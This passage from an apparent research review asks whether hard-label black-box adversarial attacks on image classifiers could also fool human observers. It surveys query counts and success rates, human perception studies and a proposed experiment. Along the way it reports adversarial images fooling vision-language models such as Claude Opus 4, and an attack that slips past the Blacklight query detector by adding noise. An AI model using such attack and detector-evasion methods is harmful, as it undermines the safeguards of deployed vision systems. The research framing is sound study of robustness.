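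The ImageNet bound of 0.2 lets every number in a picture change by a fifth of its full range. This is four times the bound in the untargeted tests and twenty times the bound proposed for people. Even so, an attacker with one photograph of the target class succeeded on only a quarter of the pictures within 1,000 queries. Thirty photographs doubled the success rate. As in the untargeted attacks, what the attacker knew before the first query helped as much as many extra queries. An attacker with one photograph succeeded less often in 5,000 queries than an attacker with thirty did in 1,000.

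The number of classes also matters. With the same picture size, network type and bound, the success rate within 1,000 queries was 31.3% on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 5.3% on CIFAR-100, which has 100. Judging by the number of classes alone, a forced choice between two names would be even easier to attack. The adversarially trained network was almost immune, though it had only ten classes. Attacks on a second defended network, trained by a related method called TRADES, succeeded on 3.6% of the pictures within 1,000 queries.

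Studies of targeted attacks often report how far the perturbation has shrunk instead of a success rate at a fixed bound. In *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2025) start with a photograph of the target class and change it step by step towards the original picture, as long as the classifier still labels it as the target class. Their attack, TEA, finds the edges in the target photograph and mostly preserves them while blending the smooth areas between them towards the original, first over the whole picture and then in small patches. Across four classifiers, TEA needed an average of 251 queries to cut the l2 distance to the original by 60%, compared with 845 for the next fastest method.

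A 60% cut still leaves a large perturbation. On ResNet-50, TEA's median distance was 59.7 after 200 queries and 53.0 after 300, so a typical picture was more than ten times as far from the original as an l2 bound of 5 allows. The attack preserves the edges of the target photograph, so the outline of the target object may still be visible, and a person who named the target class could be reporting an object that is visible in the picture.

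TEA's advantage also fades as the search goes on. When the blending stops making progress, after about 600 queries on ResNet-50, Swaminathan and Akgün switch to the semicircle search of CGBA-H. The median distance was 41.1 after 1,000 queries, compared with 52.1 for the method that had been next fastest. After 5,000 queries, both medians were about 18. TEA followed by CGBA-H reached a median of 4.0 after 20,000 queries, or a root-mean-square change of about 0.01 per number.

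## What has been tried on people, and how many answers it used

When an attack pushes a picture towards a target class and a person then names that class, the person may be right, so experiments on people need a stricter criterion of success than attacks on classifiers. They also need to count answers that determine what the next picture looks like separately from answers about finished pictures. The first kind are part of a search, while the second kind, which make up nearly all the published answers, only test its result.

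### What counts as success against a person

Any perturbation that makes a picture harder to see makes people misidentify it more often. To show that a particular pattern matters, the experimenter needs a control, which is the same picture with a different perturbation of the same size. Suppose people answer "crocodile" to 2% of unaltered banana pictures, 9% of those with the control perturbation and 12% of those with the adversarial one. Of the 10-percentage-point increase, the adversarial pattern accounts for 3 points and general damage to the picture accounts for 7.

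The picture must also still show a banana. Elsayed and colleagues kept their perturbations small enough that people with unlimited time would generally still name the original object, so a different answer after a brief glimpse counts as a mistake. They point out that this check can't work for an attack meant to fool people who have unlimited time, because those people's answers are the standard of correctness. Testing such an attack would require other evidence of what the picture shows.

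A shift of a few percentage points can meet both conditions, but it is far smaller than the effect of an attack on a classifier, which changes the answer completely. Wichmann and Geirhos likewise asked for a perturbation that makes people choose "crocodile" over "banana".

### Pictures made on networks and shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues made their pictures using an ensemble of ten networks, hoping that whatever fooled all ten would also affect people. They added a layer to each network that blurs the picture away from the centre of gaze, as the eye does. They followed the networks' gradients to push pictures of cats towards dogs, spiders towards snakes and broccoli towards cabbage, and the reverse. No pixel could change by more than 32 out of 255 brightness levels, an l-infinity bound of 0.125, which is more than twelve times the bound that Wichmann and Geirhos proposed.

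As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. On two networks outside the ensemble, the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds and completed between 140 and 950 trials each. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated the increase in errors over the flipped control at 4 to 9 percentage points. With cats and dogs, only 22 of 35 people were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the controls.

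A further condition tested whether the perturbation steers people towards a particular class. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Both answers are wrong, so general damage to the picture would not favour either. In all three groups of pictures, people chose the targeted class more than half the time. The bias was clear in quick responses but not in slow ones.

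The size of the perturbation leaves some doubt about what caused the increase in errors. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% for attacked pictures and 8.9% for controls. They suggest that large perturbations may cover parts of the animal that people need to see, while the flipped version leaves those parts clear.

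No participant's answer influenced any of these pictures. The search used gradients from the ten networks and no human trials at all.

### Smaller perturbations with unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested l-infinity bounds of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255, or about 0.008 to 0.063. They showed two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as the participant wanted and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not use it to choose between them.

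The experiment had three versions because each comparison has a weakness. In one, the networks' gradients had made one picture of a cat more cat-like and the other less so, but people might have chosen the sharper one. In another, the control was a mirror image of the perturbation, which might be less visible on that picture. In the last, one perturbation aimed at "cat" and the other at "truck", and participants answered both questions about the same pairs. Their choices depended on the question, which neither sharpness nor visibility can explain. But this version required strange questions, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

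People agreed with the networks' choice more often than chance in all three experiments. Averaged over the four bounds, their agreement was 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. At the smallest bound, participants in the last experiment agreed with the perturbation on 52% of trials, while a network that had not been used to make the pictures agreed on 85.3%.

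The smallest bound is just below the 0.01 in Wichmann and Geirhos's conjecture, but a preference between two omelettes is much weaker than calling one a cat. In the model from the start of this report, if the two judgments have independent noise, a preference of 52% means that the hidden function h differs by only about 0.07 between the pictures. Someone who answers "cat" to 1% of the pictures perturbed towards "truck" would then answer "cat" to about 1.2% of those perturbed towards "cat".

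An experimenter needs about 4,900 trials for an 80% chance of telling 52% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. One observer seldom gives that many, and even 4,900 answers would only confirm that one finished set of pictures works. Veerabadran and colleagues could detect an effect this small because the three experiments collected some 113,000 answers (about 1,170 participants with 96 test trials each), though none of the answers were used to change the pictures.

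In a separate experiment, 396 people compared pictures perturbed using transformers as surrogates with pictures perturbed using convolutional networks, and more often judged the transformers' pictures to look like the target. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. On individual pairs, people tended to prefer the perturbation with more edges, although the correlation was only 0.16.

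### Adversarially trained networks as guides

Surrogates that are themselves hard to fool produced much larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three versions adversarially trained at different strengths. They used each network's gradients to alter pictures, mostly of animals, within l2 bounds of up to 30. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds to people recruited online, who chose among nine names such as "dog", "frog" and "crab".

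With the best of the four networks as a guide and a bound of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. In targeted attacks, people chose the intended animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Both figures are corrected for lapses.

Perturbations of similar size from the ordinary ResNet-50 had only a weak effect on people's answers, and random noise within the same bound is known to leave recognition intact. Gaziv and colleagues also blended each picture with a photograph of the target animal, as far as the bound allowed, but this did not make people name the target more often. The stronger effect therefore depends on the pattern that the adversarially trained network produces.

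It is less clear whether the pictures still showed the original animal. Elsayed and colleagues needed brief exposures to produce their effect, but here the untargeted effect hardly changed between 100 and 800 milliseconds. A picture that still looks like a dog after longer viewing may contain enough of a dog for "dog" to be a fair description. Gaziv and colleagues count every answer that differs from the original label as an error, so their results don't rule this out.

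Their bound is also loose by the standards of attacks on classifiers. An l2 size of 30 is a root-mean-square change of 0.077 per pixel value, nearly eight times what an l-infinity bound of 0.01 allows. But two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so the altered picture is still much closer to its original than to an unrelated photograph.

The 119 participants worked in sessions of 130 trials, of which 100 showed the pictures under test. Their answers were again not used to make the pictures. The surrogate provided a gradient with 150,528 entries at every step, and the attack took hundreds of steps or more. The experimenters could at most use the human results to choose which of the four networks to use next time, which is two bits of information.

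A search without human trials still relies on earlier human answers, because people labelled the photographs on which these networks trained. But anyone can reuse those labels, so they use up none of a new observer's trials. Premise 4 of the argument, that no surrogate can replace the person, is too strong, because surrogates have produced perturbations that change people's answers. The effect was modest at small bounds and large at an l2 bound of 30.

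### Where robust networks and people disagree

A network used as a stand-in for people can work in some cases and still be wrong about people in many others. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for pictures on which adversarially trained networks disagree. They adjusted 130 numbers that control a picture generator's output until one network classified the picture as, say, a lion and another as a race car. Each search tried 22 pictures per round for up to 500 rounds, or at most 11,000 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels for the finished pictures, giving 10,080 answers in all.

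The four networks used to make the pictures matched an individual's answer 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority vote of the nine other people who saw the same picture matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average across the four networks had to be 50%, because the two networks in each pair always disagreed and every human answer matched exactly one of them, so the useful finding is that no network did better than the others. In a simulation, a network with the same category boundaries as people reached about 86% to 88%.

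Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 adversarially trained networks that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time, while two people's answers matched each other 81.3% of the time.

This is compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' findings, because adversarial training makes a network's answers stable only in a small region around ordinary photographs, and Reznik and colleagues' pictures lay outside such regions. But the mismatch suggests that a search on surrogates can miss weaknesses that people have. Reznik and colleagues mention Kriegeskorte's 2015 suggestion that each biological visual system may have its own adversarial weaknesses. These could remain hidden because it is difficult to run a search directly on one observer. A search of 11,000 pictures would take an observer about 16 hours at the pace of the colour study.

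### People who judge how visible a change is

Human answers have guided some adversarial searches, but those searches attacked a network. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) used an evolutionary search, which works in rounds.

1. The program creates a batch of random variations on the current best guess.
2. It queries the network and blacks out every picture that the network still classifies correctly.
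3. The person picks the remaining pictures that look most like the original.
4. The program centres the next batch on the chosen pictures and adjusts its spread to match them.

In the search that could change only the strength of the three colour channels, the person completed three rounds and picked 5 of at most 20 pictures in each. In the searches that could change individual pixels, the person completed 100 or 180 rounds and picked 2 of at most 4 pictures in each. The network received 60 queries in the colour search and 400 or 720 in the pixel searches.

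Picking several pictures from a set can give the searcher more information than a hard label. There are 15,504 ways to pick 5 pictures out of 20, so one such choice carries up to 13.9 bits, while picking 2 out of 4 carries up to 2.6 bits. The actual amount is lower because some choices are more likely than others and people are inconsistent. Still, when 20 people chose from the same sets, a typical person's five choices differed from the group average by less than one picture. This counts against premise 2, that a person's answer is worth no more than a classifier's label.

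The same procedure could attack a person if the person were asked which pictures look most like a crocodile. Salamati and colleagues mention examples that fool both people and machines, but leave testing whether their approach could find them to future work.

Other studies asked people about visibility but did not use their answers to search for a perturbation direction. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), each participant completed 34 trials, most of which involved increasing a perturbation in a fixed direction until it was just noticeable. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) reports that the NES attack on a face-recognition network averaged about 2,600 to 5,300 queries per picture, depending on the perturbation bound. Afterwards, 110 people gave 1,100 answers about whether the faces looked altered.

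### Searches that follow human choices

Psychologists and designers have long used people's choices to steer pictures towards an idea, such as a trustworthy face. In Markov chain Monte Carlo with People, the participant sees two pictures and picks the one that better fits a word. The computer keeps the chosen picture and randomly changes a copy of it to make the next comparison. This resembles the Boundary Attack, with the person deciding whether to accept each random step.

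Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, give the probability that the participant picks picture 1 as

1 / (1 + exp(−γ(ℓ_1 − ℓ_2))),

where ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 measure how well the two pictures fit the word and γ is larger when judgments are less noisy. Small random changes leave ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 nearly equal and the answers nearly uninformative, while large ones often overshoot a good picture.

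Harrison and colleagues replaced the choice between two pictures with a slider that changes one picture along a single dimension. A participant moves the slider to the position they think is best, and the next participant starts from the resulting picture and adjusts another dimension. An answer on a slider with 32 distinguishable positions could carry up to five bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two pictures.

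Harrison and colleagues compared the methods on colours, which have three dimensions, by asking for the colour of words such as "lavender". After the same number of steps, new participants rated the colours from the slider method as better matches. The advantage remained when the comparison allowed for the longer time a slider trial takes. Averaging ten people's slider positions at each step improved the match further, but took ten times as many answers.

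The experiment on faces used StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic portraits, and let people adjust its ten most important dimensions. Each step used the average of five answers. One pass through all ten dimensions, or 50 answers, was enough to produce faces that other people rated as fitting adjectives such as "serious" or "youthful". The whole experiment had 18 chains of 50 steps each, for a total of 4,500 answers from 293 people.

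Human answers can therefore guide a search, well within the number of trials people can complete, when there are few dimensions and each has a visible effect. At the same five answers per dimension, one pass through the 972 dimensions of the Bayes attack would take 4,860 answers, and one pass through all the numbers in a full-sized picture would take about 750,000. In a faint perturbation, changing most of these dimensions would also make no visible difference, so people would have no reason to prefer one value to another.

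Preference-based Bayesian optimisation uses people's choices to fit a model of what they want, then selects the next pictures to show them. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a test in which people looked for one particular material among 38. They needed 8.6 clicks on average with this method, 17.9 when the program chose the pictures the model was most uncertain about, and 18.4 when it chose at random. With so few answers, showing promising candidates worked better than trying to learn about the whole range.

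Such methods also work poorly in many dimensions. According to *SwipeGANSpace* (2024), earlier versions with sliders or comparisons suited spaces of around ten dimensions but were ineffective in the 512 dimensions of an image generator. Its method first reduces the space to directions that strongly change the image's appearance. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about choices between two images, and proposes letting the user pick one or more from a larger set to get more information from each answer.

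The table compares the searches in which human answers influenced the next stimulus. The row on boards comes from *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022), in which people filled in hidden squares of a four-by-four board, one at a time, so that the board followed a simple rule.

| Search | What people judged | Search dimension | Human answers in one search |
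|---|---|---|---|
| Salamati and colleagues, colours | closeness to the original | 3 | 3 |
| Salamati and colleagues, pixels | closeness to the original | 1,024 or 1,600 | 100 or 180 |
| Harrison and colleagues, colours, two-way choice | fit to a word | 3 | 30 |
| Harrison and colleagues, tone of voice, slider | fit to an emotion | 7 | 21 |
| Harrison and colleagues, faces, slider | fit to an adjective | 10 | 250, with 50 enough for a good match |
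| *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions* | the colour of a hidden square | 16 squares of two colours | 16 for one pass |

Only the pixel search has more than 16 dimensions. In that search, the network's labels showed which pictures were adversarial, and the person only had to choose among them. None of the other searches, except Salamati and colleagues' colour search, was meant to cause a mistake. The participants could also move far from the starting point, whereas an attack has to stay within a small perturbation bound.

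### A surrogate fitted to one person

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published work to an attack guided by a person's own answers. Wei and colleagues generated handwritten digits that lay between two classes for neural networks, such as a shape between 3 and 7. Four hundred people each named 500 of these digits. Excluding participants who failed attention checks left 116,715 answers from 246 people, or about 474 per person.

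They used the answers to retrain the networks in two stages. Training on the whole group's answers improved predictions of how people name such digits by about 20 percentage points. Further training on each person's own answers added about 5 points and improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people. Most of the improvement came from what people have in common, which favours pooling their answers, but a few hundred answers from one person were enough to capture some individual differences.

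Wei and colleagues then used the networks fitted to two people to generate digits that one person should read as, for instance, a 3 and the other as a 7. When the same two people saw these digits, they disagreed in the intended way more often than with a random baseline. Here each person's answers did shape the pictures, through a surrogate, using about 500 trials. But the digits were new and ambiguous, so neither reading was a mistake, and the experiment does not show that a small perturbation can make someone misread a clear picture.

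No published study appears to have run a hard-label attack on a person. In such an attack, the experimenter would repeatedly alter one picture within a fixed perturbation bound, choosing each change based on that person's earlier answers. Because nobody seems to have tried this, the lack of adversarial examples from such searches is not evidence that none exist.

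## What success to expect against a person

Nobody appears to have run a hard-label attack on a person, so an estimate of how well one would work has to start from attacks on classifiers. How far those results apply to people depends on the argument's four premises, none of which fully holds.

### Does the search take more answers than a person gives?

This was true of the early attacks. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) estimates that attacks developed since the Boundary Attack need 10 to 1,000 times fewer queries. With 1,000 queries, an attacker can now fool an undefended ResNet-50 on 97.5% of pictures at an l-infinity bound of 0.05.

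The premise is better supported under the conditions a test on people would probably involve. With the same 1,000 queries, the best attacks succeed only about half the time on an adversarially trained network or at a tighter l2 bound. Targeted attacks usually succeed even less often, including at very loose bounds. Liu and colleagues explain that pictures given one particular wrong label occupy a narrower region than pictures given any wrong label, and that the boundary of this region curves more sharply.

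A defender of the premise could also argue that low query counts don't include what attackers knew beforehand. HopSkipJump, which starts without a good guess, does far worse within 100 queries, and someone searching for a perturbation that changes a person's answers might also lack a good guess. The best available guess for people comes from adversarially trained networks, whose perturbations change people's answers at loose bounds. It is unknown whether this guess is good enough at tight bounds, so the premise remains open for people.

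### Is a person's answer worth no more than a label?

Noise makes each answer less informative, and it does the most harm to attacks that treat every answer as correct. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, attacked a classifier of handwritten digits and randomly changed its label on some queries. With 5% of the labels changed, HopSkipJump's median perturbation grew from 0.006 to 0.022, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel. With 10% changed, it reached 0.036. Making every query three times and taking the majority label reduced these figures to 0.007 and 0.013, but roughly tripled the number of queries.

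Their own attack, PopSkipJump, kept the perturbation at 0.006 in both cases with only about 1.4 times as many queries as HopSkipJump. PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a procedure much like the adaptive methods of psychophysics. The attacker assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between two pictures, and chooses each query that should give the most information about the curve's midpoint, slope and error rate. The attacker then uses the fitted curve to calculate how many random probes are needed to estimate the normal.

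PopSkipJump also uses much longer probes than HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump's probes are 1/d times the current distance from the original picture, while PopSkipJump's are √d/100 times that distance. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with d = 3,072, PopSkipJump's probes are about 0.55 times the distance, or about 1,700 times as long as HopSkipJump's. The longer probes made no significant difference to the results on classifiers with exact answers. If human decision boundaries are as flat as those of these networks, an experimenter could use long probes to make the answers more reliable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say that decision-based attacks could in principle work on humans, but that their own attack may need a million queries when the noise is high.

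An experimenter can also ask how confident a person is in each answer. Reznik and colleagues gave participants six buttons, three for each of two names, marked "certain", "hesitating" and "guessing". A participant's choice matched the majority answer of the others about 86% of the time overall and about 93% of the time when the participant was certain. The ratings therefore help to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

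The gain from confidence ratings is limited. Suppose the observer's impression equals the hidden function h plus normally distributed noise, and the picture is close to the boundary. A yes-or-no answer then keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the impression's information about h. An answer with six well-spaced levels of confidence keeps about 94%, so it is worth about 1.5 yes-or-no answers. Even an answer on an infinitely fine scale would be worth at most π/2, or about 1.57. Response times would probably add little to the ratings, because people tend to be slow on the same close calls that they rate as uncertain.

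Choosing among many pictures helps more. Suppose the observer sees m versions of a banana, each altered in a different random direction, and picks the one that looks most like a crocodile. If the judgments are equally noisy however many pictures are shown, one choice among eight is worth about 3.6 choices between two. But choosing among eight also takes longer. Roads and Love's participants needed a median of 8.3 seconds to pick two pictures out of eight, while Reznik and colleagues' sessions work out at about 5.9 seconds per trial. At those speeds, choosing among eight achieves about 2.6 times as much per hour as choosing between two.

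In tests on large vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, comparisons also worked better than ratings. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, asked one such model to rate from 1 to 100 how confident it was that a picture contained a dog. The ratings were nearly always 0, 5 or 95, too coarse to guide a search. When they asked whether the second of two pictures was less likely to contain a dog, the answers followed the model's internal scores well enough to guide an attack.

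The premise is therefore wrong as a general statement, but more informative answers may not make up for the noise. In the earlier example with 972 dimensions, noise raised the number of answers needed about elevenfold. Choices among eight pictures would reduce that number by a factor of 3.6, so the searcher would still need about three times as many answers as an attacker with exact labels.

### Can answers from different people be added up?

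People agree with each other more than adversarially trained networks do. Reznik and colleagues found that, on pictures designed to make such networks disagree, two people gave the same answer 81.3% of the time, while two networks not used to make the pictures did so 67.2% of the time. Perturbations often transfer even between networks, so one might expect a perturbation found using many people's answers to work on most individuals.

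But in the same study, the four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people on 65% to 72% of the pictures aimed at other networks, and on only about half of those aimed at themselves. Aiming the search at a particular network exposed errors that a search aimed at other networks missed. A search that pools people's answers targets what they have in common, so it could likewise miss an individual's weaknesses.

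Głuch and Urbanke's lower bound suggests that the number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on how many people the same set of perturbations works on. If one set worked on half of all people, the bound would fall to about one query, and an attacker could reuse perturbations found with one group on someone new. If each set worked on only one person in a million, an attacker would have to query every victim separately.

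Even when people share part of a weakness, a perturbation found by pooling their answers is less effective on each person than one designed for that person. If people share 36% of the squared length of their gradients, the earlier formula means that a shared perturbation of 0.05 works about as well as an individual one of 0.03. On an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, reducing the bound from 0.05 to 0.03 nearly halves DPAttack's success rate within 1,000 queries. Pooling is still worthwhile if the search has too few answers, but it can't help if the search fails because of the bound.

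### Can a surrogate replace the person?

Surrogates can do better than a direct search. Zhang and colleagues attacked ten vision-language models, released in 2024 and 2025, with an l-infinity bound of 32/255. Pictures made on surrogate models fooled them 32% to 93% of the time. A search of up to 1,000 queries without surrogates succeeded 5% to 51% of the time, and beat the surrogates on only one of the ten models.

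Combining surrogates with queries worked best, with success rates of 56% to 95%. On Claude Opus 4, for example, the surrogates' pictures failed 68% of the time, but further queries starting from those pictures fooled the model in about half of those failures. Surrogates similarly improved Xu and colleagues' attack on classifiers. If people are like Claude Opus 4 in this respect, showing them finished pictures, as nearly all experiments have done, would miss about half of the weaknesses that a search could find.

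It is also unclear how to choose a better surrogate for people. Among the 17 additional adversarially trained networks that Reznik and colleagues tested, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with size, ordinary accuracy or accuracy under attack, so a network that does better on robustness tests is not necessarily a better surrogate. Reznik and colleagues suggest using classifiers that model what the pictures in each class look like, because earlier work found that such classifiers predicted people's answers better on small pictures. Nobody has yet shown this for photographs like those in ImageNet.

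The premise that no surrogate can replace the person is thus too strong if the aim is to find some perturbation that works. It is still reasonable for showing that none exists, because a surrogate's failure is weak evidence that a search on the person would also fail.

### Three conditional estimates

The chance of success depends mainly on how vulnerable people are, which nobody knows. But we can estimate how often an attack would succeed if a person were as vulnerable as a particular kind of network. Suppose the person gives 1,000 answers about one picture, each right 75% of the time. Asking every question nine times and taking the majority answer leaves about 111 fairly reliable answers, so the estimate should use the attack's success rate against that network at about 100 queries.

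The table gives these rates for untargeted attacks. The last column shows what 1,000 exact answers would achieve.

| If a person were as vulnerable as | Bound | Near 100 queries | Within 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) ResNet-50, undefended | l-infinity, 0.05 | 66% | 97.5% |
| (a) ViT-B-32, undefended | l-infinity, 0.05 | 48% | 92.5% |
| (a) ResNet-50, undefended | l2, 5 | 18% | 44.5% |
| (b) a large CLIP model | l-infinity, 0.05 | 50% | 78.5% |
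| (b) vision-language models that answer in text | l-infinity, 0.125 | no figure | 5% to 51% |
| (c) WideResNet-50, adversarially trained | l-infinity, 0.05 | about 24% | 48.5% |
| (c) WideResNet-50, adversarially trained | l-infinity, 0.03 | about 13.5% | 27.0% |

In case (a), the attack would succeed on roughly half to two thirds of the pictures at the looser bound and about a fifth at the tighter one.

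Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 queries against the models in case (b) that answer in text, so their success rates are only upper limits on the rates within 100 queries. They used 57 pictures, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, report an 81% success rate with 150 queries, but this figure is hard to reconcile with their settings. The attacker first blanks out each of the picture's 49 patches to see which matter most, then improves the noise in a patch by testing 200 random changes per step, so even one such step would take more than 150 queries. They also judge success by how similar the model's answer is to another text, so their rate is hard to compare with the share of wrong labels.

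Vision language models differ so much that no single success rate could represent them all. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted success rates of about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision and over 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at larger perturbation bounds.

For case (c), no published success rate exists near 100 queries, but one can be estimated from the median query counts. At a bound of 0.05, Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 48.5% of the pictures within 1,000 queries, and half of those successes took 90 queries or fewer, so about 24% of all pictures had been attacked successfully by 90 queries. At a bound of 0.03, the median was 110 queries, and the same calculation gives about 13.5%.

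None of these figures applies to the test that Wichmann and Geirhos proposed, in which a person has to call a banana a crocodile at an l-infinity bound of 0.01. The closest published rates are for *GuidedRay*'s targeted attacks with up to 500 queries. They succeeded on 17.1% of pictures against an undefended network at a bound of 0.2, and on 1.9% against an adversarially trained network at 0.03. The rates would presumably be lower with about 100 reliable answers and a tighter bound.

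### Why 111 answers is only a rough figure

The conversion is too pessimistic about the method. When an attacker averages many different probes, an error rate of 25% raises the number of probes needed only fourfold, so 1,000 noisy answers are equivalent to 250 exact ones. Liu and colleagues' results for 200 and 300 queries would then be a better guide. They range from 75.0% to 83.5% for ResNet-50 and from 65.0% to 75.5% for ViT-B-32.

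This estimate is too optimistic about the observer, because people are right less often near the boundary, where a search spends many of its trials. If nine answers are each right 60% of the time, their majority is still wrong about 27% of the time.

Even if the 75% is correct, about five of the 111 majority answers will be wrong. An error rate of 5% more than tripled HopSkipJump's median perturbation in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' test. The rates quoted here for DPAttack come from classifiers that give exact answers, and a wrong answer could make the attack keep a change it should reject.

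An experimenter could run the planned search on networks that give noisy answers instead of relying on the conversion. The noise should depend on how close the picture is to the boundary, as it does for people. The share of pictures on which the search succeeds within 1,000 answers would then be a direct estimate of the success rate in each of the three cases.

### What ten failures would mean

Suppose an experimenter attacks ten pictures, runs 1,000 trials on each, and never succeeds. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the probability of ten failures would be 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If each had a 5% chance, the probability would be 0.95^10, or about 60%.

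By Bayes' rule, ten failures would multiply the odds of a 50% vulnerability, relative to no vulnerability, by about 0.001, and the odds of a 5% vulnerability by about 0.6. The result would be strong evidence against case (a) at a bound of 0.05 but very weak evidence against a rarer weakness.

The next table also shows how many pictures the experimenter would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. The hours are based on 5.9 seconds per trial, the pace of Reznik and colleagues' sessions.

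| Chance of success per picture | Chance that ten searches all fail | Pictures for a 95% chance of a success | Trials | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, close to ViT-B-32 and CLIP | 0.1% | 5 | 5,000 | 8 |
| 24%, case (c) at a bound of 0.05 | 6% | 11 | 11,000 | 18 |
| 13.5%, case (c) at a bound of 0.03 | 23% | 21 | 21,000 | 34 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 | 59,000 | 97 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | 299,000 | 491 |

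Ten failures at a bound of 0.05 would be fairly strong evidence that a person is less vulnerable than the adversarially trained network, but ten failures at 0.03 would not. At the $12 an hour that Reznik and colleagues paid, wages would be about $1,160 for 59,000 trials and about $5,900 for 299,000. One observer could not reasonably give that many answers, so the experiment would need several people, and we would learn less about each of them.

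These probabilities assume that the ten searches are independent. If all ten shared a flaw, such as a starting pattern that suits networks but not people, they would all fail together, and we would learn almost nothing more from ten failures than from one.

### A direct test

An experiment on one observer could reduce this problem as follows.

1. Choose ten pictures that the observer names correctly, and fix the perturbation bound and the list of possible names beforehand.
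2. Run the search on noisy networks until it works reliably within 1,000 answers.
3. Try the search on the observer with a loose bound, such as the l2 size of 30 at which pictures made on adversarially trained networks already change people's answers. If it fails there, a failure at a tighter bound means little.
4. Run the ten main searches at the tighter bound with 1,000 trials each, starting from patterns made on adversarially trained networks.
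5. Stop changing the pictures and collect new answers, 100 for each finished picture and 100 for the same picture with its perturbation turned upside down.

The new answers in step 5 are necessary because a search with noisy answers tends to pick pictures that did well by chance. If the observer gives the wrong name in at least 59 of 100 new trials, luck is an unlikely explanation, since a picture with a true error rate of 50% would reach 59 only about 4% of the time. The upside-down perturbation is the control, as in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, and can also reveal a partial effect that a count of successes would miss.

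The hardest practical problem is the observer's memory. Someone who has seen several hundred versions of the same banana knows that it is a banana. Some classifiers have a comparable defence, such as Blacklight, which compares each query with recent ones and detects an attack when too many are alike. When Liu and colleagues tested it on ViT-B-32, RayS and ADBA failed on every picture within 100 queries. Their own attack avoided detection by adding random noise to its queries, and succeeded on 43% of the pictures.

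Random noise would not make a person forget the banana. The experimenter could instead mix the ten searches together, show each picture only briefly, and add unaltered photographs of all the named objects, so that recognising a familiar picture helps the observer less. The experimenter could also divide each search among many observers who see each picture only a few times. This mostly solves the memory problem, but the search could then find only weaknesses that people share.

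The main searches and the new answers take 12,000 trials per observer, or about 20 hours and $240 in wages, not counting the trial run at the loose bound and the added photographs. Each observer in Hong and colleagues' colour study completed about as many trials. A single observer could therefore provide good evidence for or against a vulnerability like that of an undefended network at a bound of 0.05. If a search succeeds on only one picture in a hundred, the same 12,000 trials would end without a success nine times out of ten.
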